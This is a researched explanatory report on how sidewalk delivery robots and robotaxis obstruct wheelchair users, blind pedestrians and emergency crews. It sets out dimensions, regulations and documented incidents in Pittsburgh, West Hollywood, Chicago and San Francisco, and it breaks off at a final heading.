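# How delivery robots and driverless cars block disabled pedestrians and emergency crews

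## Delivery robots, driverless cars and the people whose way they can block

A delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries goods along sidewalks, either driving itself or steered remotely by a person. A driverless car drives itself on public roads with no human driver inside, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Companies in the United States now run thousands of delivery robots and thousands of driverless cars. Both stop when their software finds no way forward that it rates as safe. Most people can walk or steer around a stopped machine, but a wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk often can't, and a fire engine on a narrow street may not be able to either.

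### How the machines move, and why they stop

A typical delivery robot stands a little above an adult's knee. Starship, which operates in eight countries, says its robot weighs about 83 pounds without cargo and travels at about 4 miles an hour, a brisk walk. The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, a British museum's catalogue entry for a machine made in 2017, lists it as 22.4 inches wide, 27.4 inches long and 22.5 inches tall without the flagpole. Serve Robotics, whose robots carry restaurant orders in American cities, has a model that can reach 11 miles an hour, but in Chicago, Serve and its competitor Coco say their robots go no faster than 5, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*.

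A driverless car is an ordinary-sized passenger car with extra sensors and computers. Serve Robotics estimates in its *Form 10-K* for 2024, the annual report that a listed US company files for investors, that an average car carries over a thousand times the kinetic energy of one of its robots. That difference is relevant to collisions, but not to a robot standing still in someone's way.

Delivery robots and driverless cars work through similar steps, but the cars do so faster and over longer distances. The machine first locates itself. Starship's robots do this by combining camera images with satellite positioning, on routes and crossing points the company has already mapped. The machine then detects what is around it. Starship uses twelve cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and sensors that time the return of a light pulse, while Serve's robots also carry lidar, which measures distance by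 laser. Serve's software sorts what the sensors detect into sidewalk surface, intersection, traffic signal, obstacle, pedestrian or vehicle, and predicts where the moving things will go. The machine uses that prediction to choose a path and a speed.

All of this holds only within the operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the machine is designed to work, such as certain mapped sidewalks or certain cities in certain weather. A machine that cannot continue enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that engages by itself if the power or the computer fails. Robots also stop when nothing has failed. A Starship robot slows for an object beside it and stops completely for one in front. At the curb, the company's rule is "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." On Serve's robots, the onboard system overrides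 a remote supervisor who is about to steer the robot into something.

A stopped delivery robot or driverless car won't run anyone over, and a few seconds' pause gives its software more information. But this case for stopping rests on the assumption that the stop harms no one, which is true only if everyone nearby can get past.

Stopping also gives a human time to help. In remote assistance, people in an operations center advise or direct a machine that is stuck or uncertain. How much they do varies. Serve's supervisors step in at some intersections and when a robot cannot get through. One supervisor can look after several robots at once, and the company sends someone if a robot needs physical help. At Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, remote agents do not drive the cars. They answer queries from the driving system, about a construction zone for instance,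 as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* explains. Waymo told Axios that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

Remote supervision relies on data networks that often fail or slow down, as Serve acknowledges in its 2024 filing. If a robot stops to wait for advice over a bad connection, it stays where it is. During testing, a company can put a safety driver in the car or have a handler walk beside the robot. That person can take over on the spot, which is the quickest way to clear a path, but commercial services mostly run without one.

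Driverless cars routinely request help. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the state regulator's data for July to September 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or around 1,760 a day in California. The total doesn't distinguish a short pause beside traffic cones from a stop in front of an ambulance, so it can't show how many people were blocked.

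### How many there are

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September. Sidewalk robots have multiplied faster. Serve had just over 100 at the end of 2024 and over 2,000 a year later. By the end of March 2026, its robots were working in 44 cities across 14 states, according to Kataria (2026) in *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*. Starship says its robots make about 125,000 road crossings a day worldwide.

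These numbers matter because they affect exposure, the number of times a machine meets a given kind of person or situation. A single robot may go weeks without meeting a wheelchair user on a narrow ramp, but a whole fleet will not. If, as a hypothetical rate, one Starship crossing in ten thousand ended with a robot stopped in front of someone who could not get around it, that would happen to twelve or thirteen people a day.

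### What counts as an accessibility harm

An accessibility harm is a loss of safe passage for someone who has no easy way around, whether or not anything is hit. In Chicago, where Serve and Coco both operate, Anthony Jonas, whom CBS News interviewed, came around a corner, stumbled over a robot and caught an eyelid on its flag; the cut needed stitches. This was a collision injury that could have happened to anyone, not an accessibility harm. Josh Robertson, out walking with family, moved out of the way of an approaching robot. That was a nuisance, perhaps a serious one if it happens every day, but Robertson had somewhere to step. Robertson later started a petition, and the most common complaint in the responses was that robots stopped in the middle of sidewalks or crosswalks. Some responses concerned people who use wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. A stopped robot can cause them an accessibility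 harm, because they may have to turn back or go out into traffic.

The harm depends as much on who is there as on what the machine does. Two stops of the same length can delay one person by half a second and leave another stranded in the street. This makes the harm hard to measure, because a record of the machine's movements alone will show two identical events.

In its annual report for 2025, Serve warned investors that accessibility concerns, or a failure to comply with disability access laws, could bring legal claims, operating restrictions and damage to its reputation. The equivalent list of warnings a year earlier did not include this risk. Starship says that between 17% and 25% of its British customers report having a disability or living with someone who does. Delivery to the door can help a lot when someone finds it difficult to get to the shop, but the robots can still get in the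 way of wheelchair users on their route.

First responders, meaning police, firefighters and ambulance crews answering an emergency, can be blocked just as wheelchair users can, despite their sirens and legal priority, because their vehicles are large. A fire engine is around eight feet wide and cannot mount a sidewalk full of people, so on a street with parked cars along both sides, one stopped car can close the only lane. Crews can reverse and try another street, as an ambulance had to when a robotaxi blocked its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, but that takes time. The delay affects a patient, or someone in a burning building, who never comes near the car and won't appear in its sensor data.

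An officer can get into a stalled robotaxi and drive it away, and emergency services now train for this. A wheelchair user blocked by a stuck delivery robot has no such authority and may not be able to move the 83-pound machine. For both emergency crews and disabled pedestrians, an ordinary pause by the machine can do serious damage, and any one machine rarely meets either group.

### Ramps, clear widths and a worked example

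A curb ramp, or curb cut, is a slope cut into a curb so that wheels can pass between street and sidewalk. A pedestrian access route is the continuous clear path that US accessibility guidelines require along a sidewalk. The U.S. Access Board, the federal agency that drafts accessibility standards, sets the dimensions of both in its *Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines*. The route must be at least 48 inches wide, not counting the curb. Where it is narrower than 60 inches, it must have a passing space 60 inches square at least every 200 feet. A curb ramp must also be at least 48 inches wide, not counting any flared sides, and may rise no more than one inch in twelve except where the ground makes that impractical. A ramp that runs straight down to the street must have a clear area 48 inches square at its foot, within the width of the crosswalk.

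On a 48-inch-wide path between a wall and a six-inch curb, a Starship robot that has pulled over as far as it can and stopped, facing along the path, takes up 22.4 inches. That leaves 25.6 inches for people to pass.

A person on foot, about 20 inches across the shoulders, can walk through the gap beside the robot. A manual wheelchair 26 inches wide, a common adult size, is too wide by less than half an inch. Even a slimmer chair would in practice need far more room than its own width, because the user's hands are on the wheels and nobody steers perfectly straight. Corada, a reference site for accessibility rules, gives the minimum width under older rules for routes on building sites as 36 inches, with 32 allowed for a stretch no more than 24 inches long, such as a doorway. The robot is 27.4 inches long, so the gap beside it is too long for the 32-inch allowance and the 36-inch minimum applies.

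| Where the robot stops on a 48-inch path | Widest gap left | Width the building-site rules ask for | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one edge, facing along the path | 25.6 in. | 36 in. | 10.4 in. |
| Against one edge, turned sideways | 20.6 in. | 32 in. | 11.4 in. |
| In the middle, facing along the path | 12.8 in. | 36 in. | 23.2 in. |

Even in the last case, someone on foot can squeeze past sideways or step off the curb for a couple of paces, but a wheelchair user cannot get down the curb.

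Passing spaces don't help much if the robot can't move. A robot at the edge of a 60-inch space leaves 37.6 inches, which is enough for a wheelchair user to pass, but the two must either meet there or both move there. If the robot has stopped 80 feet from the nearest space to wait for a remote assistant, the wheelchair user can go back to the space, but the robot will still be in the way.

The widths are the same on a curb ramp, but a robot there is more dangerous because someone coming off a crosswalk has the robot in front of them and the street behind them, with the signal about to change. This happened to a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh in 2019.

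The example is deliberately a tight one. Many sidewalks are much wider than four feet, and a robot at the edge of a broad downtown sidewalk blocks nobody. Robots also steer around people, and most stops end quickly. But on plenty of older sidewalks, poles and trash cans leave less than 48 inches clear even without a robot.

The 48-inch figure also isn't binding everywhere. The guidelines became final in August 2023, but they become enforceable standards only when other federal agencies adopt them (Federal Register, 2023). The Department of Transportation adopted them in December 2024 for new and altered transit stops, the limit of its authority under the Americans with Disabilities Act (Federal Register, 2024). The Justice Department, whose adoption would cover ordinary city sidewalks, had not acted by October 2025, according to Streetsblog USA's *PROWAG Passed. Now What?* (2025).

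### Who makes the rules

Cars and sidewalk robots fall under different authorities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for cars, grants exemptions and can act against defects. States decide whether and where driverless cars may operate. In California, for example, Waymo needed a state commission's approval in August 2026 to expand into Sacramento and San Diego. Cities tend to have the least authority, although their fire and police departments deal with the results.

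In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's survey of that summer's policy, notes that the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning a hazard that arises because a system's design cannot handle a situation, even when no part is broken. The letter set no performance standard. A bill then introduced in Congress would give legal force to emergency geofences, temporary digital boundaries used to clear driverless cars from an area and keep others out. Cars would have two minutes to comply. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief backed the bill, which suggests that a city can require little on its own.

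Sidewalk robots are mostly a matter for states and cities. According to Serve's 2024 filing, they are generally allowed on most American sidewalks by default, and more than twenty states and a number of cities have passed laws expressly permitting them. San Francisco, however, restricts the robots, and Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. Chicago runs a pilot program under permits from two city departments, and the program lapses after May 2027 unless the city council acts. Those permits require Serve and Coco to report injuries, but that requirement doesn't cover a wheelchair user who has to wait in the road for a robot to move and isn't hurt.

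## Reported cases: delivery robots and disabled pedestrians

In October 2019 a graduate student in Pittsburgh described a robot blocking the ramp ahead of a wheelchair user who was in the road. The student reported no injury. Campaigners, journalists and Starship still refer to the case. Robots have also obstructed disabled people by failing to give way on narrow paths, by repeatedly moving to the same side as the person trying to pass, and by getting stuck. These faults have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

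### Waiting in the only passage: Pittsburgh, 2019

Starship announced in August 2019 that it would deliver food at the University of Pittsburgh. Before the robots ran on their own, the city required the company to meet with a local accessibility program and a neighborhood development group to get permits, because officials were "explicitly concerned" about wheelchair users and blind pedestrians, according to Martines (2019), in *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*.

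Over the summer, a handler usually walked several feet behind the robots on campus. By mid-October there were about 25 robots, and they were running without handlers. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in chemical engineering who uses a power wheelchair, described the change in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, a CityLab essay excerpted by NCDJ, a center for disability journalism. A handler can move a badly placed robot before anyone complains, so supervision may have hidden the fault.

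Alisa Grishman, a wheelchair user who founded the advocacy group Access Mob Pittsburgh, had the same problem before Ackerman did. The Spoon, a food technology site, relayed a local radio report that a Starship robot had blocked Grishman on a sidewalk earlier in October. Grishman told Martines about getting stuck behind a robot that idled in a curb cut for three light cycles, apparently in the same encounter. City signals commonly take one to two minutes per cycle, so the wait would have been three to six minutes. Grishman seems to have been on the sidewalk side of the ramp, where the robot caused a long delay but no danger. The robots were still running two or three weeks later.

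On the afternoon of Monday, October 21, Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, at Bigelow Boulevard. A robot sat motionless on the curb cut on the far side. It did not cross with the pedestrians and was still there when she reached the curb with the walk signal about to end. She writes in her essay that the traffic light then turned green while she was in the street. She got onto the sidewalk by driving her wheelchair up the curb outside the curb cut, which jolts her painfully and can leave the chair stuck halfway up.

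Ackerman posted a thread about it on Twitter that afternoon. Less than two hours later, the university replied that it had paused testing, as The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported.

Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologized on Tuesday morning. He said the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that a mapping error at that intersection had put this one in the wrong place. By Tuesday night, the company had reviewed video from the robot's camera and issued a new statement without the apology. The company said it was glad to see that Ackerman had been able to travel "past the robot without stopping."

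Ackerman answered the same day, in The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident* (2019). She said she had seen the robot, moved to the side and reached the sidewalk by going partly over the slope of the curb. By "trapped" she meant she had to change her path. She didn't think it mattered how long she took to get past the robot, "because it shouldn't have been where it was."

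These accounts are hard to reconcile. A person scrambling out of the road might well not stop, but in an essay published a month later, Ackerman described herself as "sitting in the street" as the light changed. The footage might settle the point, but the news reports include only Starship's description of it. The robot's position is much less in doubt. Ackerman said it was on the ramp, Starship's first statement explained how it got there, and the company changed its map to leave more room at that corner even after withdrawing its apology. The case is therefore good evidence of what the robot did, but weaker evidence of how long Ackerman was exposed to traffic. In both accounts, she had to climb a curb beside an occupied ramp, which is an accessibility harm.

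The robots returned under human supervision that Friday, four days after the pause began (Martines, 2019, *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*). By then, Starship had changed the mapped routes "where necessary" to leave more space at crossings. The company also agreed to meet the city, the university and the accessibility program in November. In January 2020, the university said the service was operational, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

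Correcting the map is a sensible fix for a robot that stops at points set on its map. To clear the ramp for an approaching wheelchair, the robot would also need software that recognizes the wheelchair and a rule for what to do next. Ackerman doubted that there was a good place for a robot to wait: "I don't see a reasonable explanation for where it's going to go." A robot behind the ramp is on the sidewalk, where someone coming up from the street needs room to turn. A wide corner has enough room for this, but on a cramped one the robot would still be in the way, only a few feet from where it was before, though the person it blocks is more likely to be out of traffic.

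Blind pedestrians have a separate reason to want the ramp clear, because many ramps have tactile paving, a strip of raised bumps that marks the edge of the street. Pittsburgh City Paper noted local worries that a low robot parked there could endanger people who can't see it, but the paper named nobody who had fallen.

### Failing to yield on a narrow path

On the same Monday, Heather Tomko, a public health researcher at the university who uses a wheelchair, came up behind a robot in the middle of the sidewalk outside a group of student residences and couldn't get past it on either side. Tomko told Martines that the only option in such a spot would be to turn back and find another place to cross. The robot was partway along the sidewalk, so a misplaced waiting point at a corner can't explain this incident.

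Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights advocate, arranged an encounter with a delivery robot about six months after Ackerman's essay came out, and describes it in *The robots occupying our sidewalks*. The city council of Mountain View, California, had voted in May 2020 to allow Starship's robots. Girma and a guide dog, Mylo, walked past one while a companion filmed, then stopped about ten feet farther on and turned to face it. The robot halted about a foot from the dog's nose. Girma waited for it to back up or go around, but it did neither, and Girma eventually walked around it.

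The robot avoided a collision by stopping for what was in front of it, as Starship designed it to do. But Girma was testing whether it would yield, and stopping alone doesn't clear the way. If a robot waits for a clear path and the person ahead can't move aside, both stay stuck until a remote operator or a passerby steps in. Girma, who has full mobility, points out that this was an inconvenience for someone able to walk around the robot. With the robot hard against one edge of the 48-inch path, a wheelchair user would have had 25.6 inches to get past.

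This was a single trial with one dog, and Girma doesn't report the sidewalk's width or how long the wait lasted. A longer wait might have brought in a remote operator. Still, the case is unusual among these because a disabled person planned the encounter to see what the robot would do. Anyone with a delivery robot on their street could repeat the test.

Lisa Johnson, Starship's head of public affairs, said that after the Pittsburgh encounter the company put a lot of time into teaching its robots to recognize mobility devices, according to BBC's *Making AI delivery robots disability-friendly and 'cautious pedestrians'*. Starship Technologies' *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) describes the procedure. When the software detects a wheelchair, the robot becomes more cautious and a human pays closer attention. If the robot and the wheelchair user meet on a narrow path, the robot announces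 that an operator is taking over, and the operator reverses it out of the way. This is better than standing still, provided that the software recognizes the wheelchair and an operator is free.

Starship admits that its robots can't yet recognize white canes well enough to announce themselves to the people holding them. Canes are thin, Johnson explained, and "the robots don't encounter canes very often." The company has been running sessions with sight loss charities so that the robots encounter more of them. It also says that guide dogs treat the robots like any other street furniture, based on tests with Guide Dogs UK and a visit to a society for blind people in Sheffield. But Girma's dog, Mylo, tensed when the robot came close and then sat down. Even when a guide dog stays calm, a robot can still block its owner's path.

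The Sheffield visit came just before Starship launched there in the spring of 2026. Outside the United States, there have been more warnings about such standoffs that year than documented cases. In June, the British walking charity Living Streets wrote to the transport secretary that when a robot keeps to the sidewalk and there is no room to pass, "a blockage is created." The charity argued that this is most dangerous for a wheelchair user with no curb ramp nearby, or for a blind person whose guide dog has learned never to lead them into the road. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), which prints the letter, names no one this has happened to. The argument makes sense for narrow sidewalks, but the letter has no information on how often such blockages happen.

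Starship ended its Sheffield pilot after five months. Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* links the withdrawal to vandalism, including snapped flags and robots marked with "off our street." The company said the pilot had run its course and it was reviewing the results. In April, an MP had asked what assessment the government had made of the robots' effect on wheelchair users and visually impaired people. Lightwood (2026), a junior transport minister, replied that the government knew the robots were in use and would legislate on small delivery vehicles when parliamentary time allowed.

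### Mirroring a person's moves: West Hollywood, 2025

Mark Chaney, a therapist and disability advocate with cerebral palsy, uses crutches for short distances and a mobility scooter for longer ones. On Friday, September 12, 2025, he was riding home from a medical procedure, in more pain than usual, when he came up behind a Serve robot on a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California. He began filming on his phone. The entertainment site Suggest reports that he did so because he and the robot had nearly bumped into each other earlier, an incident Chaney described to a local television station.

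In the video, the robot moves slowly, stops at odd moments and takes up about half the sidewalk. Landymore reports in *Delivery Robot Torments Disabled Man* that the robot swerves into Chaney's path each time he tries to pass, and brakes in front of him several times. Finally it cuts across his path, drives on for about half a second and stops abruptly, and his scooter runs into the back of it. At 4 miles an hour, a scooter covers about three feet in half a second, so even an alert rider would have had very little room to react. Chaney's speed isn't known, but he was accelerating to get around the robot.

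The fullest account is Harter's (2025) Los Angeles Times report, *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*, which Disability Scoop also published as *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*. Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, told the newspaper that the robot blocked him wherever he went and that its movement "seemed really intentional." Serve said the software meant to predict pedestrians' paths and yield to them had instead "caused the robot to impede their way." The robot then sensed a pedestrian very close and came to a full stop, which the company called its fail-safe state.

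Serve didn't describe the sequence, but it could have gone like this. The robot is on the left half of the sidewalk with the scooter behind it. The software predicts that the scooter will stay on the left, so the robot moves right to let it through. Chaney, who has seen the robot in his way on the left, is already steering right. He finds the right side blocked and steers left, but the software updates its prediction and the robot moves left as well. When two people do this in a corridor, one of them usually stops and waves the other on. Chaney had no equivalent signal to give, and each time he tried to get around the robot, it swerved again.

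Unlike the robot in the standoff with Girma, which yielded too little, this one was yielding, but badly, because its software predicted Chaney's movements too late or incorrectly. Making the robot more cautious in the same way could make the problem worse, since a robot that reacts to every small change in a person's course will swerve more often. A simpler rule, such as holding a straight line at the edge of the path while someone overtakes, might have let him through. Stopping is the safest response when someone steps in front of a robot, but the final stop made things worse here because the robot was in front of a moving scooter.

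Serve's account of the mechanism is credible, partly because a company gains little by blaming its own safety system, but Serve and Chaney still dispute whether the robot reversed. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney said that the robot "backed into me" after the impact. Serve denied this and said the robot had only stopped abruptly, according to Suggest. ABC7 also wrote that the robot had "repeatedly" hit Chaney, whereas the newspaper described a single collision after repeated blocking. Serve has the robot's wheel and motor records, which should show whether it reversed.

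Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views on TikTok and Instagram in under two weeks. Much of the response was hostile, though opinion on his own TikTok account mostly favored him. Commenters accused him of staging the collision for money, declared themselves "team robot" and mocked his disability, and he received death threats. One comment saying he had hit the robot on purpose got more than 1,800 likes. Serve attributed the swerving to its own software, which undercuts the claim that he staged the collision. Chaney said he hadn't made the video to sue anyone but hoped for "reparation and change". He also said his scooter had been malfunctioning since the crash.

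The company responded by expressing regret and promising improvements. Chaney asked it to set up an accessibility council. That December, one of Serve's co-founders told Fortune (2025), "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." The software on the West Hollywood robot was meant to give way to people, but it had to determine which movement would do that at each moment, and it chose the wrong one several times in a row.

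### Blocking when stuck: Chicago, 2026

Becca Ostien was running in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighborhood on the morning of August 31, 2026, when a cluster of Coco delivery robots filled the sidewalk ahead of her. Video of the robots spread in early September. Coco said that a "sidewalk deployment error" had caused several robots to reroute at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The company apologized and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, fixed the routing behavior that caused the jam and added safeguards.

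A group of delivery robots can block a pedestrian who could have squeezed past any one of them. Two robots the size of Starship's, side by side, take up 44.8 inches of a 48-inch path, and three would more than fill a 60-inch passing space. The robots also obstruct each other, so a cautious robot that would normally steer around a stationary object may find only more robots in its way.

Nobody reported that the cluster had stopped a disabled person. Ostien's caption was a joke about a crowded running route. A runner can step into the street, but a wheelchair user who arrived during those minutes could have been blocked. The case still counts as evidence because the fault lay in how Coco dispatched its robots, regardless of who was on the sidewalk. Tests of how a single robot behaves near a wheelchair would not have found that fault.

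Chicago residents were already annoyed with delivery robots when the video appeared. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported residents' complaints about robots jamming the sidewalks. In March, a Serve robot and a Coco robot had crashed into bus shelters two days apart, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, a page from GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by May, the Chicago petition against the robots had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 entries in its section for incidents.

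Coco's robots can also help blind pedestrians. In April 2026 the company arranged to send the hazard data its robots collect to BlindSquare, an app for blind pedestrians, so that users can learn of obstacles in real time, according to Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*. Serve shares with cities what its robots detect about missing curb ramps and potholes. The delivery itself may help disabled customers more than this data does, but only if they can use the service. Tomko would have liked food brought to the door but couldn't reach down into a Starship robot from a wheelchair. Girma tried to order from one, but the app didn't work with VoiceOver, the iPhone's built-in screen reader.

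### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen, and it may be more useful for finding a design flaw than thousands of uneventful trips. Serve says that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around mobility devices, but the West Hollywood incident raises the question of whether those tests included a scooter overtaking from behind. The day after the Pittsburgh incident, Starship said that it had completed "positive and thorough" testing with disability organizations, but its robot had still waited on a ramp.

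Cases are much less useful for estimating how often a robot blocks someone. In Pittsburgh, three wheelchair users described being obstructed within about three weeks, in one neighborhood with about 25 robots. Grishman and Tomko had founded accessibility groups and Ackerman was outspoken on the subject, so all three were more likely than most people to speak up. To calculate a rate, one would also need to know how many times that month a robot passed a wheelchair user without blocking them. Nobody published that number, so the three reports are consistent with robots that nearly always block wheelchairs and with robots that rarely do.

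Publicity also distorts the record. Grishman's wait of three light cycles led to no pause, while Ackerman's thread led to one in under two hours. The difference had at least as much to do with Twitter as with the robots. People who quietly turn back and take another street leave no record. After what happened to Chaney, a disabled person with a similar video has good reason to keep it private. A fall in public complaints could therefore mean that the robots have improved or that people have had enough of the abuse.

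Accounts of these cases also change as people repeat them. *Delivery Robots*, a web page from the same British walking charity, Living Streets, lists the robots as "banned" from the University of Pittsburgh, but they were back on the sidewalks in four days. The BBC correctly reports that they were gone for "several days". The error exaggerates the university's response and would mislead anyone who counted bans to measure how serious the problem was.

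The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these questions. Their robots record video, position and speed, and their staff receive the complaints. In October 2019 Martines asked Starship how many complaints it had received about access to sidewalks and how it evaluated them. Harris-Burland did not respond to either question.

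## Reported cases: driverless cars and emergency crews

When a driverless car gets in an emergency crew's way, what happened is easier to reconstruct than when a delivery robot blocks a pedestrian, because crews file reports, wear body cameras and talk to dispatchers who log the time of each call. San Francisco has some of the oldest of these records. In December 2022 the state allowed driverless cars on the city's streets at all hours. Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were soon running them in daytime traffic.

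### Hoses, wires and a fire engine: San Francisco, 2023

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained about 15 fire department reports of Cruise and Waymo cars interfering with crews. One describes a Cruise car that rolled toward a fire scene on Hayes Street on January 22, 2023. A firefighter who feared for the hoses and colleagues shouted at the car twice and banged on its hood. The car stopped only after the firefighter smashed a window.

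On February 9, police and fire crews responded to an explosion and fire in the Sunset District. A Waymo car crept toward a hose that firefighters had just charged, meaning filled with water under pressure. A car that drives onto a charged hose can cut off water to the firefighters using it. Police body-camera video shows an officer ordering the car to stay and putting a burning flare in front of it, but the car kept inching forward. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection. It isn't clear from the video whether the software failed to detect the flare or detected it but had no rule for what a flare means.

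After a windstorm on March 21, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and into fallen overhead wires from the city's transit lines. The wires caught on the cars' rooftop equipment, and the firefighter who wrote the report said one car dragged a heavy line for half a block. The line had no current running through it.

According to the report from Pine Street on April 26, a Cruise car stopped just behind a parked fire truck and did not move. Firefighters stopped their work to prod the car and pound on its windows until one rolled down, and then spoke by radio to a Cruise employee, who apologized for the "inconvenience". The car still didn't move right away. A firefighter replied that the delay could have been a matter of life and death if someone had needed rescuing by that truck.

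The cars on Hayes Street, in the Sunset and among the fallen wires kept moving when they should have stopped, but the car on Pine Street failed to leave. Making the cars generally more cautious might have protected the hoses, but would probably have caused more stops like the one on Pine Street.

Each report is a single firefighter's account. Most of the incidents dated from April, when the cars may have been causing more trouble or crews may have started writing more of it down. One note from April 26 reads "Number 3 today!" By then, no driverless car had run over a firefighter or caused harm to a fire victim. In August, the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides, put the year's written reports at about 50 and noted that neither company disclosed its own count.

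Cruise told Mission Local that it was constantly improving its technology, had a great relationship with the fire department and was proud of its safety record. Waymo sent a long statement, which the site linked to but did not quote. One fire official praised the companies' representatives as good partners but added that "they do not have a good product."

On August 17, a Cruise car and a fire truck heading to an emergency collided in San Francisco's Tenderloin district. The crash sent the car's passenger to the hospital, according to *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* (Hetzner, 2023). Days earlier, a state commission had voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand, over the objections of the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, who had said it wasn't firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles". After the crash, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in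 the city while the state investigated.

Cruise said the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light, which made its path harder for the car to predict. That is believable, but fire trucks do this routinely and the law allows it. Software that predicts other vehicles will keep to their lanes will be least reliable when a fire truck is responding to a fire. General Motors abandoned Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024, so the later cases all involve Waymo.

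### Dark signals and busy hotlines: San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, explains that the company set up these checks out of caution when its service was young. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

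In a blackout, hundreds of cars reach dark signals during the same hour. One car's request for confirmation is no trouble, but even if only a small share of the cars send one, the requests arrive together. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them.

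*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a city filing to the same commission, describes how this affected emergency crews. The clock times below come from both the company's filing and the city's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire unit reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters move it so that other units can get in. |
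| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote agents pile up. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline to ask the company to move that car. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sends driverless car companies a message to avoid the area. |
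| 5:37 p.m. | The city sends the message again. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue and has stopped a fire unit. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again to ask when a Waymo team will reach the car blocking the ambulance. Waymo suspends its ride service. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't describe the patient, so its filing doesn't establish that the delay caused an injury. SFMTA also doesn't explain why the ambulance couldn't back out and take another street. On Grant Avenue, the first fire unit had reached the scene at 5:36 p.m., four minutes after dispatch, and the car delayed another unit.

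The car at the substation complicates Waymo's explanation. Firefighters had to deal with it at 2:20 p.m., nearly three hours before the backlog of requests that the company blames for the evening's stops. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in those early hours. That could be true if this car stopped for another reason, such as the fire or arriving emergency vehicles, but in that case more remote agents might not have helped.

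Dispatchers could not get through to Waymo quickly by phone either. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Their dispatch center was handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

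Waymo had an earlier warning about the hotline. On June 8, 2025, during a previous activation of the city's emergency center, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. SFMTA says the company acted that day only after the mayor sent a text message. No blackout had overloaded the remote agents then, so heavy demand from dark signals can't have been the hotline's only problem.

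Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., and one city transit vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo. This was partly because Waymo let passengers finish their trips, a policy that Sam Cooper, a Waymo manager, explained at a city hearing in March 2026. Some cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law center at Stanford University, noted in a commentary that freeing one robotaxi might require moving another first, which is difficult when remote agents handle each car separately. Coco's sidewalk robots in Chicago jammed in a similar way the following summer.

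### Were there 1,500 stalled cars?

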